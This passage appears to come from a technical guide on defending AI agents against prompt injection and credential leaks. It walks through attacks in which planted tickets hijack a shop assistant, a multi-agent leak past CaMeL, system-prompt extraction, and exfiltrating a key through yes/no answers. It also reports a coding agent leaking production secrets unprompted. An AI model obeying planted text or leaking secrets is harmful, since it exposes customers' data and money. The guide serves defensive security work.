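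Pinning creates ongoing review work, because even a corrected spelling mistake blocks the tool until someone reviews the new text. It also cannot detect harmful instructions that were present when the tool was approved. Automatic scanners can look for these, but only if they can read the descriptions. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 servers (83%) required a login first, so a team would need an account before it could inspect the tools. Sohail's scanner found nothing harmful on the seven open servers, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 35%.

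A server can also change its behaviour without changing its description. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites `postmark-mcp`, an email package that had 15 clean releases before someone added code that stole the emails. Pinned descriptions would not have revealed this. A team that runs such a package itself can pin the version and review each update, but a team that uses a remote server has to trust the operator or send the server less data.

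### aiAuthZ: policy and keys on a separate host

Kodathala's paper presents a gateway that keeps its policy and its users' keys on a machine the agent has no credentials for. Each user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use number. By default, the gateway rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. Each tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message, so the agent can act only for a limited time after a person has written something.

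Kodathala tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times per model. A model failed a scenario if any run produced the dangerous call. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner and the attacker was someone else.

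A comparison of designs on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* is more informative. In that study, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The full design blocked all nine cases. A version that checked only argument values blocked four, because the other five involved an outsider using a tool that the owner also needed. Without knowing who was asking, the policy had to allow the tool for both or for neither. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler designs instead of running other developers' products, so the result shows the value of checking identity but does not rank those products.

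The signature would not stop the man's planted ticket. His text takes effect in Maria's session after she has sent a properly signed message, so the gateway correctly identifies her as the user. Only the rule about who owns the order blocks his refund. In the paper's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, checking identity also contributed nothing, while a list of approved payees blocked seven calls that served the attacker. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Both models had resisted the attacks without any defence, so on these tasks the gateway only made the agents less useful.

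### A gateway or a check in the agent's own program?

Progent and an ownership check written into the refund tool both run on the same host as the agent. Kodathala objects that an attacker who steers the model can also influence checks that run there. This is a serious problem for a coding agent, which may be able to run commands and edit the file that contains its rules. It matters much less for the shop's assistant, whose three tools cannot change any code. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ directly with Progent or a similar system, so we don't know how much aiAuthZ's separate host adds.

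A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. In Kodathala's tests with two agent products, the model still had the product's built-in tools for commands, files and the web, and it used them for the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. AgentCorruption exploited a similar gap. Teams can scan the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, but a stronger measure is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. A built-in web tool can still run there, but it can't bypass the gateway to send data out.

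The gateway also becomes a valuable target. In aiAuthZ it holds the policy, every user's key and the secrets for connected services, so an intruder who takes it over defeats the whole design. Attackers have targeted LiteLLM, which is in a similar position, through the software flaw mentioned earlier and through tampered copies, which Kodathala reports were downloaded about 47,000 times in three hours. Because errors count as refusals, a gateway failure also stops every agent at once.

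For one assistant with three tools, checks inside the tools are probably enough, and they avoid creating a new target for attackers. A company with dozens of agents from different teams has a better case for a gateway, because otherwise it would have to find and audit the same check in dozens of places. In both cases, the payment system should verify delegated tokens itself. If the gateway could obtain tokens only by exchanging those of logged-in customers, an intruder who controlled it would be limited to those customers' orders.

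## What if each call is allowed but the sequence does harm?

The support staff's version of the shop's assistant can look up any order and email any customer, because their work requires both. Suppose Priya, who works on the support desk, asks it to tell Maria when the replacement for order 4417 will arrive. The search returns another of the man's old tickets, which contains an instruction to send him the latest order record. The assistant looks up Maria's order, which includes her home address, and emails it to him. The gateway allows both calls, since Priya may read any order and the man is a customer.

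### What a check on one call misses

When the gateway checks the email, it has the man's address and the text, but no record that the text came from Maria's order. A rule could search outgoing emails for order numbers, but a model can leave the number out and reword the rest. The gateway could instead record that the assistant had opened Maria's order and, from then on, block emails to anyone but Maria. That would stop the leak, but Priya could no longer deal with two customers in one conversation.

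Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this a compositional authorisation failure, meaning that every action passes its own check but the sequence breaks the policy. In one of their tests, a calendar agent could share information in small pieces, up to a total the user had agreed to. With the open model Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each call with the task's purpose made almost no difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total, even without a guard.

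Adding memory does not solve every case. Pandey and colleagues prove that some leaks are invisible to any monitor that watches one run at a time, unless it also raises false alarms. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It offers slot 10 when a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when the same period is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so each offer looks innocent, but someone who knows the pattern can work out the secret. The policy has to compare two runs, a and b:

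if request(a) = request(b) and permitted(a) = permitted(b), then disclosed(a) = disclosed(b)

Here "permitted" means the information the assistant may use, which is the list of free slots. The rule compares runs, and a run always matches itself, so no single run can break it. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, however good its model is.

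The proof does not cover Maria's order, because her record passes from one call to the next within a single run and software can track it. For the calendar, a team can prevent the leak by having the software write the offer with access only to the free slots, not the reasons.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data when it arrives, carries the labels through every step, and refuses a call whose destination is not allowed to receive data with those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

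When a model combines two texts, the software cannot tell which parts of its output came from which text, so it gives the output the stricter label. The output is untrusted if either text was, and only people who may read both texts may read it:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For Priya's request, the labels develop like this:

| Text that enters the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
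|---|---|---|
| Priya's request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| The man's ticket | Untrusted; staff and the man | Untrusted; staff and the man |
| Maria's order, with her delivery note | Untrusted; staff and Maria | Untrusted; staff only |

The software then applies two rules. An action with real consequences, such as a refund, is allowed only in a trusted context. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The man isn't allowed to read this data, so the software blocks the email to him. It would also block the email without an attack, if the model had confused two customers.

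Unfortunately, it would also refuse the email to Maria. She is allowed to read her own order but not the man's ticket, so once the agent has read the ticket, she is no longer an allowed reader of the context. Applying labels this simply makes an agent less useful with each item it reads.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs avoid this by keeping retrieved text away from the model that plans the work. Both build on Willison's 2023 idea of giving tools only to the planning model and having a second, quarantined model read untrusted text.

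FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, stores a tool result in a variable if its label is stricter than the context's. The planning model receives only the variable's name. It can pass the name to a tool, or use the quarantined model to process the contents and store the answer in a new variable. For Priya, the planning model would look up the order, use the quarantined model to write a short note with the delivery date, and email that note to Maria. The note's label comes from the order alone, so Maria may receive it. The man's paragraph stays in its own variable, and the planning model never receives it.

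CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, whose team includes one of CaMeL's designers, explain that the planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program. For Priya it might write:

```
order = get_order("4417")
note = quarantined_llm("Write a note giving the delivery date", order)
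send_email(to=order.customer_email, body=note)
```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks a policy before every tool call. Planted text cannot add a call, but it can affect which of the program's existing branches runs and corrupt the data inside a call. If the program took an email recipient's address from a ticket, whoever wrote the ticket would choose the address, and only the policy check could stop the email.

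The designs differ most when the right action depends on what a document says. If Priya asks the assistant to "do whatever Maria's ticket asks", CaMeL's planning model has to write the program without knowing what that is. The FIDES planner may open the ticket, but then its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer issue a refund. Instead, it can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the ticket reports damage. A policy may allow a yes or no from an untrusted source, because an attacker can convey little with one bit. The man could make the answer wrong, but he could not use it to name his own order.

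Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the benefit of FIDES is in the share of tasks that agents still completed when nobody attacked:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
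|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average of task completion rates fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss is intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably fail even fewer tasks, but they still cannot complete those that the policies forbid.

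The best recent figures for CaMeL come from Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), who developed a rival system. Their paper, *ToolFence*, found that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL on any of four models. With Qwen3-max, however, CaMeL cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 66.3% to 43.1% and raised the average time per task from 6 to 82 seconds. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker adapts to the defence, also measured attack success rates below 5% against CaMeL.

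Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack much like the one on GitHub's MCP server. A planted issue makes an agent open a file of secrets, which FIDES labels private. When the agent tries to post the contents as a public comment, FIDES blocks it because comments accept only public data. The weakness is that FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default, so a team that forgets to label its ticket search gets no protection for that tool. Under deny by default, unlabelled tools would count as untrusted and private.

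Labels leave other gaps. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so pinning is still needed to guard against a changed description, as in case 9. Their basic design checks policies before tool calls but not before the final answer, and the final answer is how data leaked in EchoLeak. An attacker who can observe the order of an agent's calls may also learn something from that order. A planted paragraph could still mislead the quarantined model and put a wrong delivery date in Maria's note.

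### When one agent hands text to another

A label protects data only while it stays attached. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The orchestrator requested a list of job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and instructed a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the list to an outside address.

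The first two agents treated the planted text as data and ran their programs as written. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats every request as a trusted instruction from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted text as part of that request and wrote a program with an extra step to email the attacker. The system as a whole failed even though every agent followed CaMeL's rules.

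Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that labels are kept when one agent hands over to another. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker who understands the flaw can target it. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

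### Agenra and its checked core

Labels alone neither limit how often an agent acts nor tie a message to one recipient. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that combines labels with such limits. For Priya's request, an Agenra policy could require the email's text to come from a function that extracts the delivery date and the address to come from a lookup in the customer directory. It could also limit the assistant to sending one email.

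| Call the assistant proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Delivery date to Maria's address | Allow |
| Full order record to Maria's address | Refuse, because the record is confidential |
| Delivery date to the man's address | Refuse, because the directory lookup did not return it |
| Text from another function to Maria's address | Refuse, because the text has the wrong origin |
| A second email, even if the first failed | Refuse, because the first attempt used up the limit |

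The part of Agenra that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. Ordinary Python code translates the policy and passes each call to the Lean core. The proofs rule out certain errors in the core, on conditions that the shop has to meet:

| What the proofs cover | What they assume |
|---|---|
| A checked argument came from the function that the policy names | The software reports every input, and the function does what it should |
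| Under supported policies, confidential data leaves only through an approved release step | The labels are right, and the release step really removes the secrets |
| Each permission stays within its limit, and failed attempts count | Calls run one at a time, and every call passes through the core |
| A certified change to the limits keeps every workflow that the old policy allowed | The task is new, and other services respond as before |

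All four also depend on the Python code, which has no such proof. Like Cedar's analyser, the proofs cannot show that the shop forgot to write a rule. The first policy that Shivakumar and colleagues tested lacked the rule about the text's origin, and in a later replay it allowed five calls with text from the wrong source. Even with that rule, the agent could run the approved function on an attacker's text and send the result, so the researchers had to add a further rule, about the function's input.

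Widening a permission can break a workflow that used to be allowed, and Agenra's proofs about policy changes address this problem. Suppose one permission allows one refund on a toaster and the next allows one refund on a kettle. The shop then widens the first to cover either item. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so a kettle refund now uses up the wider one. A toaster refund then fails, because the remaining permission allows only a second kettle refund. In a test set, Agenra's checks certified all 21 changes that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every old workflow but also permits a second email.

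In Shivakumar and colleagues' own trials, planted text made an agent on a Qwen model send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to none, as did a guard they had written by hand. The agent completed its task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs, with or without a guard, so correctly refusing a call does not return a diverted agent to its task. The attacks never succeeded against three set-ups of Claude models, even without a guard. The paper reports no AgentDojo results.

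### Never all three at once

Willison's lethal trifecta suggests never giving one agent all three of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, a rule that needs no labels. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent with all three can leak data even without an attacker, by copying a secret from a permitted read into a permitted message.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session unless a person supervises it: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is broader than the trifecta, which concerns only data theft, because the third property includes actions such as refunds.

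Priya's assistant has all three properties, and removing any of them takes away something she wants:

| What the shop removes | What still works | What Priya loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Order lookups and emails that she requests herself | Any help with reading tickets |
| Private data | General answers to customers' questions | Anything about a particular order |
| Sending and changing | Summaries of tickets and orders | Emails and refunds, which she has to carry out herself |

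The last row is a reasonable choice for a first release, and many teams could stop there. Its rule is easy to check from a list of tools, whereas labels have to be right for every source. But the rule forbids much of what people buy agents for, such as answering email or fixing reported bugs. Splitting the work between two sessions doesn't help if the second treats the first one's summary as an instruction, as the notification agent did. Labels allow all three properties in one agent and block only the flows that would do harm.

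### A model as judge

Fixed rules have trouble with requests that nobody foresaw. If Priya asks the assistant to send a customer the warranty form from a shared drive, a policy without a rule for drive searches will block the search. A second model could judge whether the search serves her request, but it can make the same mistakes as the first.

ToolFence combines the two. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the source that every sensitive argument must come from, and how many times the agent may use the tool. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list. If a permission is missing, a separate reviewer model decides whether the request needs it, and the code checks the call again before it runs. If Priya asked for a £38 refund on order 4417, the list would allow one refund with exactly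 those values, and the code would refuse the man's order without consulting a model.

Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence to find out what each contributes. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, under a mixture of planted text and false memories:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
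| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without the reviewer | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| ToolFence without checks on argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |

ToolFence's value checks provide most of its security, and its reviewer preserves most of the agent's usefulness. Without the reviewer, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence. Having a model judge every call was slower than using ToolFence and let more attacks through.

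ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It took 1.6 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 13 times for CaMeL. Its developers ran these tests themselves, using attack texts fixed in advance, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

Longer attacks succeeded much more often. On AgentLAB, a benchmark where the attacker spreads instructions over several records that the agent reads in turn, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. Li and colleagues explain that scattered instructions can make a harmful step look necessary for the job, so the reviewer grants too broad a permission. In the shop, one ticket might mention that replacement orders need a confirmation sent to the warehouse, and another might give the man's address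 as the warehouse's, which could fool an employee too.

A judge is also limited by the information it receives. Pandey and colleagues gave nine models each step of the scheduling leak separately. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times, about as often as it blocked harmless steps. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. Given both runs together, eight models detected the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17. For Maria's order, the gateway should give the judge the labels as well as the email, because the email alone doesn't show where its text came from.

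If a rule can express the condition, such as requiring a refund to match the customer's order, using a model as a judge adds cost and another way to fail. A model is more useful for deciding whether a request needs something the rules omit, provided that code enforces a maximum the model cannot raise.

### When to ask a person

Software can also send a refused call to a person. This works only if the person reads the request, and there is reason to doubt that people do. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, asks its user to approve every tool call that does more than read. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic, note that users accept the vast majority of such requests. Careful users could do the same, since most requests are legitimate. A better test would mix in harmful requests and measure how often people refuse them.

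Support staff would still be likely to approve calls out of habit. If the assistant asked about 500 calls a day and one in 10,000 were harmful, they would see a harmful one every 20 days, after about 9,999 that were fine. Few people would stay alert for that long.

The first remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this is an overlooked benefit of labels, because software needs to ask only about calls that it cannot show to be safe. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, their version of FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply so that it can avoid unnecessary conflicts, and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The tasks that FIDES lost are also less of a concern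 than they appear, because the usual comparison is with an unrestricted agent and counts a blocked call as a failure, although a person could have approved it.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of each action. If the warehouse manager emails a list of ten refunds, Priya can approve the email once. But every instruction in the email then counts as trusted, including any she missed. She should see the full text the model will receive, with nothing hidden by formatting. The refund rules should still apply to each payment.

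The second remedy is to ask people only the questions they can answer better than software. The gateway should refuse a refund on someone else's order, because there is no good reason to allow it. Millstone and colleagues likewise do not let an approval override a refusal by the data's owner. A person is more useful when an action is hard to undo and the decision depends on judgement, as with a large refund for damage that no database records.

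As with refunds above £50, the approver also needs to see the evidence itself instead of the assistant's account. If the shop let its staff release confidential emails, the request about Maria's order should show Priya:

| Information | In this case |
|---|---|
| The exact action and recipient | An email to the man, with his name and address |
| The complete content | The full text, including Maria's home address |
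| Where the content came from | Order 4417, which belongs to Maria |
| What else the model had read | A past ticket that the man wrote |
| Why the software stopped the call | The man is not allowed to read Maria's order |

She might well say yes if she saw only the first row, because emailing customers is the assistant's job, but the third and last rows make the mistake obvious. Microsoft's Agent Framework already shows the tool and the label that caused the stop, but Microsoft calls its approvals coarse and is asking developers how to explain them better.

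Finally, an approval should cover only the call that the person saw. In Agenra, it applies once, to one operation with exact argument values, so even a one-word edit by the agent needs a new approval. Otherwise a hijacked assistant could get approval for a harmless note to a customer and then send Maria's address instead. Millstone and colleagues add that the request must wait where the agent can neither read nor forge the answer, and that it should expire and count as refused if nobody responds.

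## How are credentials kept out of prompts and logs?

The refund rule, the labels and Priya's approvals all sit between the agent and the shop's systems. Anyone with the payment system's key can bypass them by sending refund requests from their own computer. The shop must therefore keep the key out of everything the model reads, and out of the logs of those texts.

### Why the context cannot hold a secret

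Suppose the shop's developers put the payment key in the system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it. The model can still output anything it can read, so a planted ticket might cause it to repeat the key in an answer, put it in an email, or attach it to the address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

A filter could search every answer for the key, but the model can write it backwards, encode it, or spread it over several messages. It doesn't even have to write the key. Each character of a random key made of letters and digits is one of 62 possibilities. If the model truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about a 32-character key, an attacker needs about

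32 × log₂ 62 ≈ 191

questions to work it out, and no single answer contains anything a filter could recognise.

An API key pasted into a prompt can leave copies behind even if the model never reveals it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where those copies can end up. Software may copy the key into the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error reports, most of which are designed to keep text and make it easy to find. Model providers may also cache recent prompts to save computation.

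OWASP's 2026 list includes this problem as Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08), which replaced the 2025 category System Prompt Leakage. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new category covers everything the model receives and the user does not see, such as tool schemas and retrieved policy text. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will find hidden text, and this advice therefore applies to all of it. A hacker known as Pliny published the full system prompt and tool definitions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 953,659 characters in all, on the day of its release in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026).

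The harm depends on what the hidden text contains. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates exposure from informational, if the text holds no secrets or security rules, to critical, if it holds credentials or the application relies on it to decide who may do what. The shop would lose nothing if someone published its instructions to be polite and refund damaged goods within thirty days. But if the prompt also told the assistant to skip the review for customers who mention the code GOLD, anyone who read it could use the code to skip the review. The shop should look up a customer's status in its own records instead.

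### How credentials get in

| Route | How it could happen in the shop | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A developer adds the payment key so that the model can pass it to a tool | The tool's own code fetches the key |
| Tool configuration | A tool's schema asks the model for a key, or a file that lists MCP servers contains passwords | Schemas have no credential fields, and files refer to secrets by name |
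| Environment variables (settings that the system passes to a program) | An agent that can run commands prints them all | The agent's process starts without any secrets |
| Files | A coding agent opens a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords | Production passwords stay off the agent's machine |
| Error messages | A service rejects a request and sends it back in full, with the key | The model receives only an error code and a short explanation |
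| Tool results | A tool prints its request for debugging, and the output enters the context | The tool returns only named fields |
| Pasted text | An employee pastes a failed request into the chat | The chat software detects the key and refuses to send it |

The first two routes often occur together. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* gives the example of a tool that sends notifications. The tool's developer makes the notification service's key a required argument, and then has to put the key in the system prompt so that the model can supply it. The developer can fix this in a few lines by removing the argument and having the function that sends the notification fetch the key itself.

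Security specialists disagree about whether it is safe to keep an agent's credentials in environment variables. Auth0 considers a key safe on the same machine as the agent, and even in the same process, as long as it never enters the context. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, object to giving an agent's process any secret through environment variables, files or forwarded connections, because an agent that can use a key directly can also reveal it. Auth0's arrangement is safe for the shop's assistant, because none of its three tools can read an environment variable. The objection in *CapSeal* applies to a coding agent that can run any command, because a single command could bring every variable into its context.

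Developers sometimes list their password files in an ignore file such as `.claudeignore` to keep a coding agent from opening them. Auth0 recommends keeping these lists but warns against treating them as a security boundary, because they don't affect what the developers' own code puts in the prompt.

An agent can leak secrets without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reports a case from November in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the computer's variables instead and repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The article adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A tool that returns one named setting at a time, on a machine with no production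 passwords, would be a better control than another warning.

### How often credentials leak

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public projects on GitHub every year. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files during 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when the company found them. The true share may be higher, because GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of secret. The company partly blames official set-up guides, which show developers how to write a key straight into a file they may later publish.

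In November 2026 another security company, Apiiro, reported a leak caused by a feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command in a settings file, including any password in it. Some developers then publish the file with the rest of their project. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 secrets from 1,994 projects, including database passwords. *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 in shared settings, saved chats and old versions of projects. These add up to 2,282, so the two articles probably count differently.

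Neither scan gives a rate, because nobody knows how many such files exist. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* cites a rate from a smaller review by the security company Lakera. Among about 46,500 software packages, 428 included the Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files (7.7%) contained credentials. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in hundreds of public projects, in the instruction files that developers write for their coding agents.

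The best academic figures are for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found that 520 of the sampled skills (3.1%) leaked credentials, 437 by mistake and 83 by design. At that rate, the whole marketplace would contain about 5,200 leaking skills.

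The most common mistake was a line of debugging code that prints a credential, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws in the badly written skills. In an ordinary program, the printed line goes to a screen or a log that only developers read, but agent software adds it to the model's context, so anyone who can talk to the agent can ask for it. Developers can look for such flaws before release. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) does this for MCP servers by tracing each secret through the code, from where the program obtains it to anywhere it could escape.

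It is less clear that coding agents leak more credentials than people do. GitGuardian found an exposed credential in 3.2% of the changes that Claude Code helped to write in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. But Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 changes in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human developers, so the yearly average overstates the gap at the end of the year.

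### One refund through a credential broker

A credential broker lets the assistant use the payment system without ever having its key. Maria's refund would go through it like this:

1. The model requests `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount. The tool has no field for a key.
2. The gateway checks the request against the policy. If it refuses, the broker does nothing.
3. The broker looks up which credential this tool uses and obtains a short-lived token, such as the one-minute token from the earlier section on permissions.
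4. The broker attaches the token and sends the request to the payment system. The address comes from the broker's own settings, because a hijacked model that could choose the address could have the token delivered to an attacker.
5. The payment system replies. The broker copies the fields that the assistant needs, such as the refund number and status, into a new message and discards the rest.
6. The model receives that message and tells Maria that her money is on its way.

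In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, the agent refers to a secret by name, and the broker likewise releases it only after the gateway has authorised the call.

A team could easily overlook step 5 because most replies contain no secrets. Copying only named fields is safer than searching each reply for text that looks like a key. The broker can still run a search as a second check, and it has an advantage over other filters because it can look for the exact token it just sent.

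Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker in September 2026. Code in an isolated environment sent GitHub a request with no credential, and GitHub treated it as a logged-in user's, so the broker must have added the key on the way. Other checks looked for credentials in the environment variables, in the request as the code had prepared it, and in 12 common file locations. The code also contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, to test whether the broker would attach the key to requests for the wrong address. All 16 security checks passed.

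The product's own developers ran sixteen checks, which show that the design can work but don't measure how often it fails. None of the checks covered redirects, where an approved service forwards a request to another address. The EchoLeak attack got data out through an approved service in much this way, so a buyer should test redirects first.

One connection in the experiment failed because the broker put the key in a request header, while the service expected it in the URL. Nothing leaked, but to avoid such failures a team has to check where each service expects its key. Keys in URLs also need extra care, because many programs log every URL they request.

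### Handles, proxies and workload identity

Developers can separate an agent from its credentials in several ways, and the main designs differ in what the agent receives instead.

| Design | What the agent has | Where the credential is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque handle | A name or code that stands for the credential | In the broker | The handle is as good as a key if the broker accepts it from anyone |
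| Credential-injecting proxy | A local address to which it sends its requests | In the proxy | A harmful request also leaves with the credential attached, unless the proxy checks its contents |
| Workload identity | No stored secret, because the platform confirms which program is asking | The platform issues one on demand, for a short time | Any code that can reach the issuing service can ask for one |

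In CapSeal, the handle that stands for a key is also a capability, as in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, and permits only certain kinds of request within one session. CapSeal's broker also runs commands on remote machines, so the login key never leaves the broker. Jin and colleagues describe a working prototype and a plan for testing it against injection and misuse.

A proxy is easier to add to existing software, which only has to send its requests to a different address. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for AI agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, `.env` files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. In the new design, each agent runs beside a separate program that holds the keys and forwards each request with the right key added. The program also limits the destination, size and number of requests. Those limits would not stop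 the man's refund, which is a small request to an approved address.

Workload identity removes the stored key, so employees can't paste it into a prompt. The platform that runs a program signs a short-lived statement identifying the program, and other services accept the statement or exchange it for a token. However, AgentCorruption worked because the agent could request this kind of credential. The shop should give the identity to the broker and block the agent's access to the service that issues it. The broker can then log in to the shop's vault, an encrypted store for secrets, without a stored password of its own.

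*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents something like the passkeys that people use to log in. The agent uses a separate key for each service, and the keys stay inside a piece of hardware. An intruder who copied the agent's memory would not get the keys, but could still use the hardware while they controlled the agent.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software still has no standard way of handling secrets. For the shop's assistant, it is enough for each tool's code to fetch its own key from a vault. A broker is worth the extra work for a company with many agents, or for any agent that can run commands.

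### What a hijacked agent can still do

If the shop left out its ownership rule, the broker would attach a valid token to the man's refund just as it would to Maria's, so an attacker could use a credential through the agent without seeing it.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These are four of them:

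| Threat | Score without a broker | Score with a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Planted text steers the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Logs or error messages expose a secret | 16 | 8 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgements. The first looks optimistic, because a broker gives employees less reason to paste a key but does not stop them. The third is more convincing, because moving a key into a broker does not change the key's permissions. The shop also has to ask the payment company for a key that can only issue refunds.

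A broker also puts many secrets in one place. GitGuardian's researchers found a bug in Smithery, which hosts many MCP servers, that exposed a single powerful token. An intruder could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 servers and obtain the keys of thousands of customers. A breach does less damage if the broker issues short-lived tokens than if it stores permanent keys.

Even so, misuse through the agent is usually less harmful than theft of the key. A stolen key can work from anywhere until someone revokes it, and the gateway has no record of its use. A hijacked agent can make only the calls that the policy allows, and the log records every call. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues similarly for tokens that last for one task, since an attacker who steals one has little time and few permissions. It lists more engineering work and more frequent logins as the drawbacks.

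### Where one conversation leaves copies

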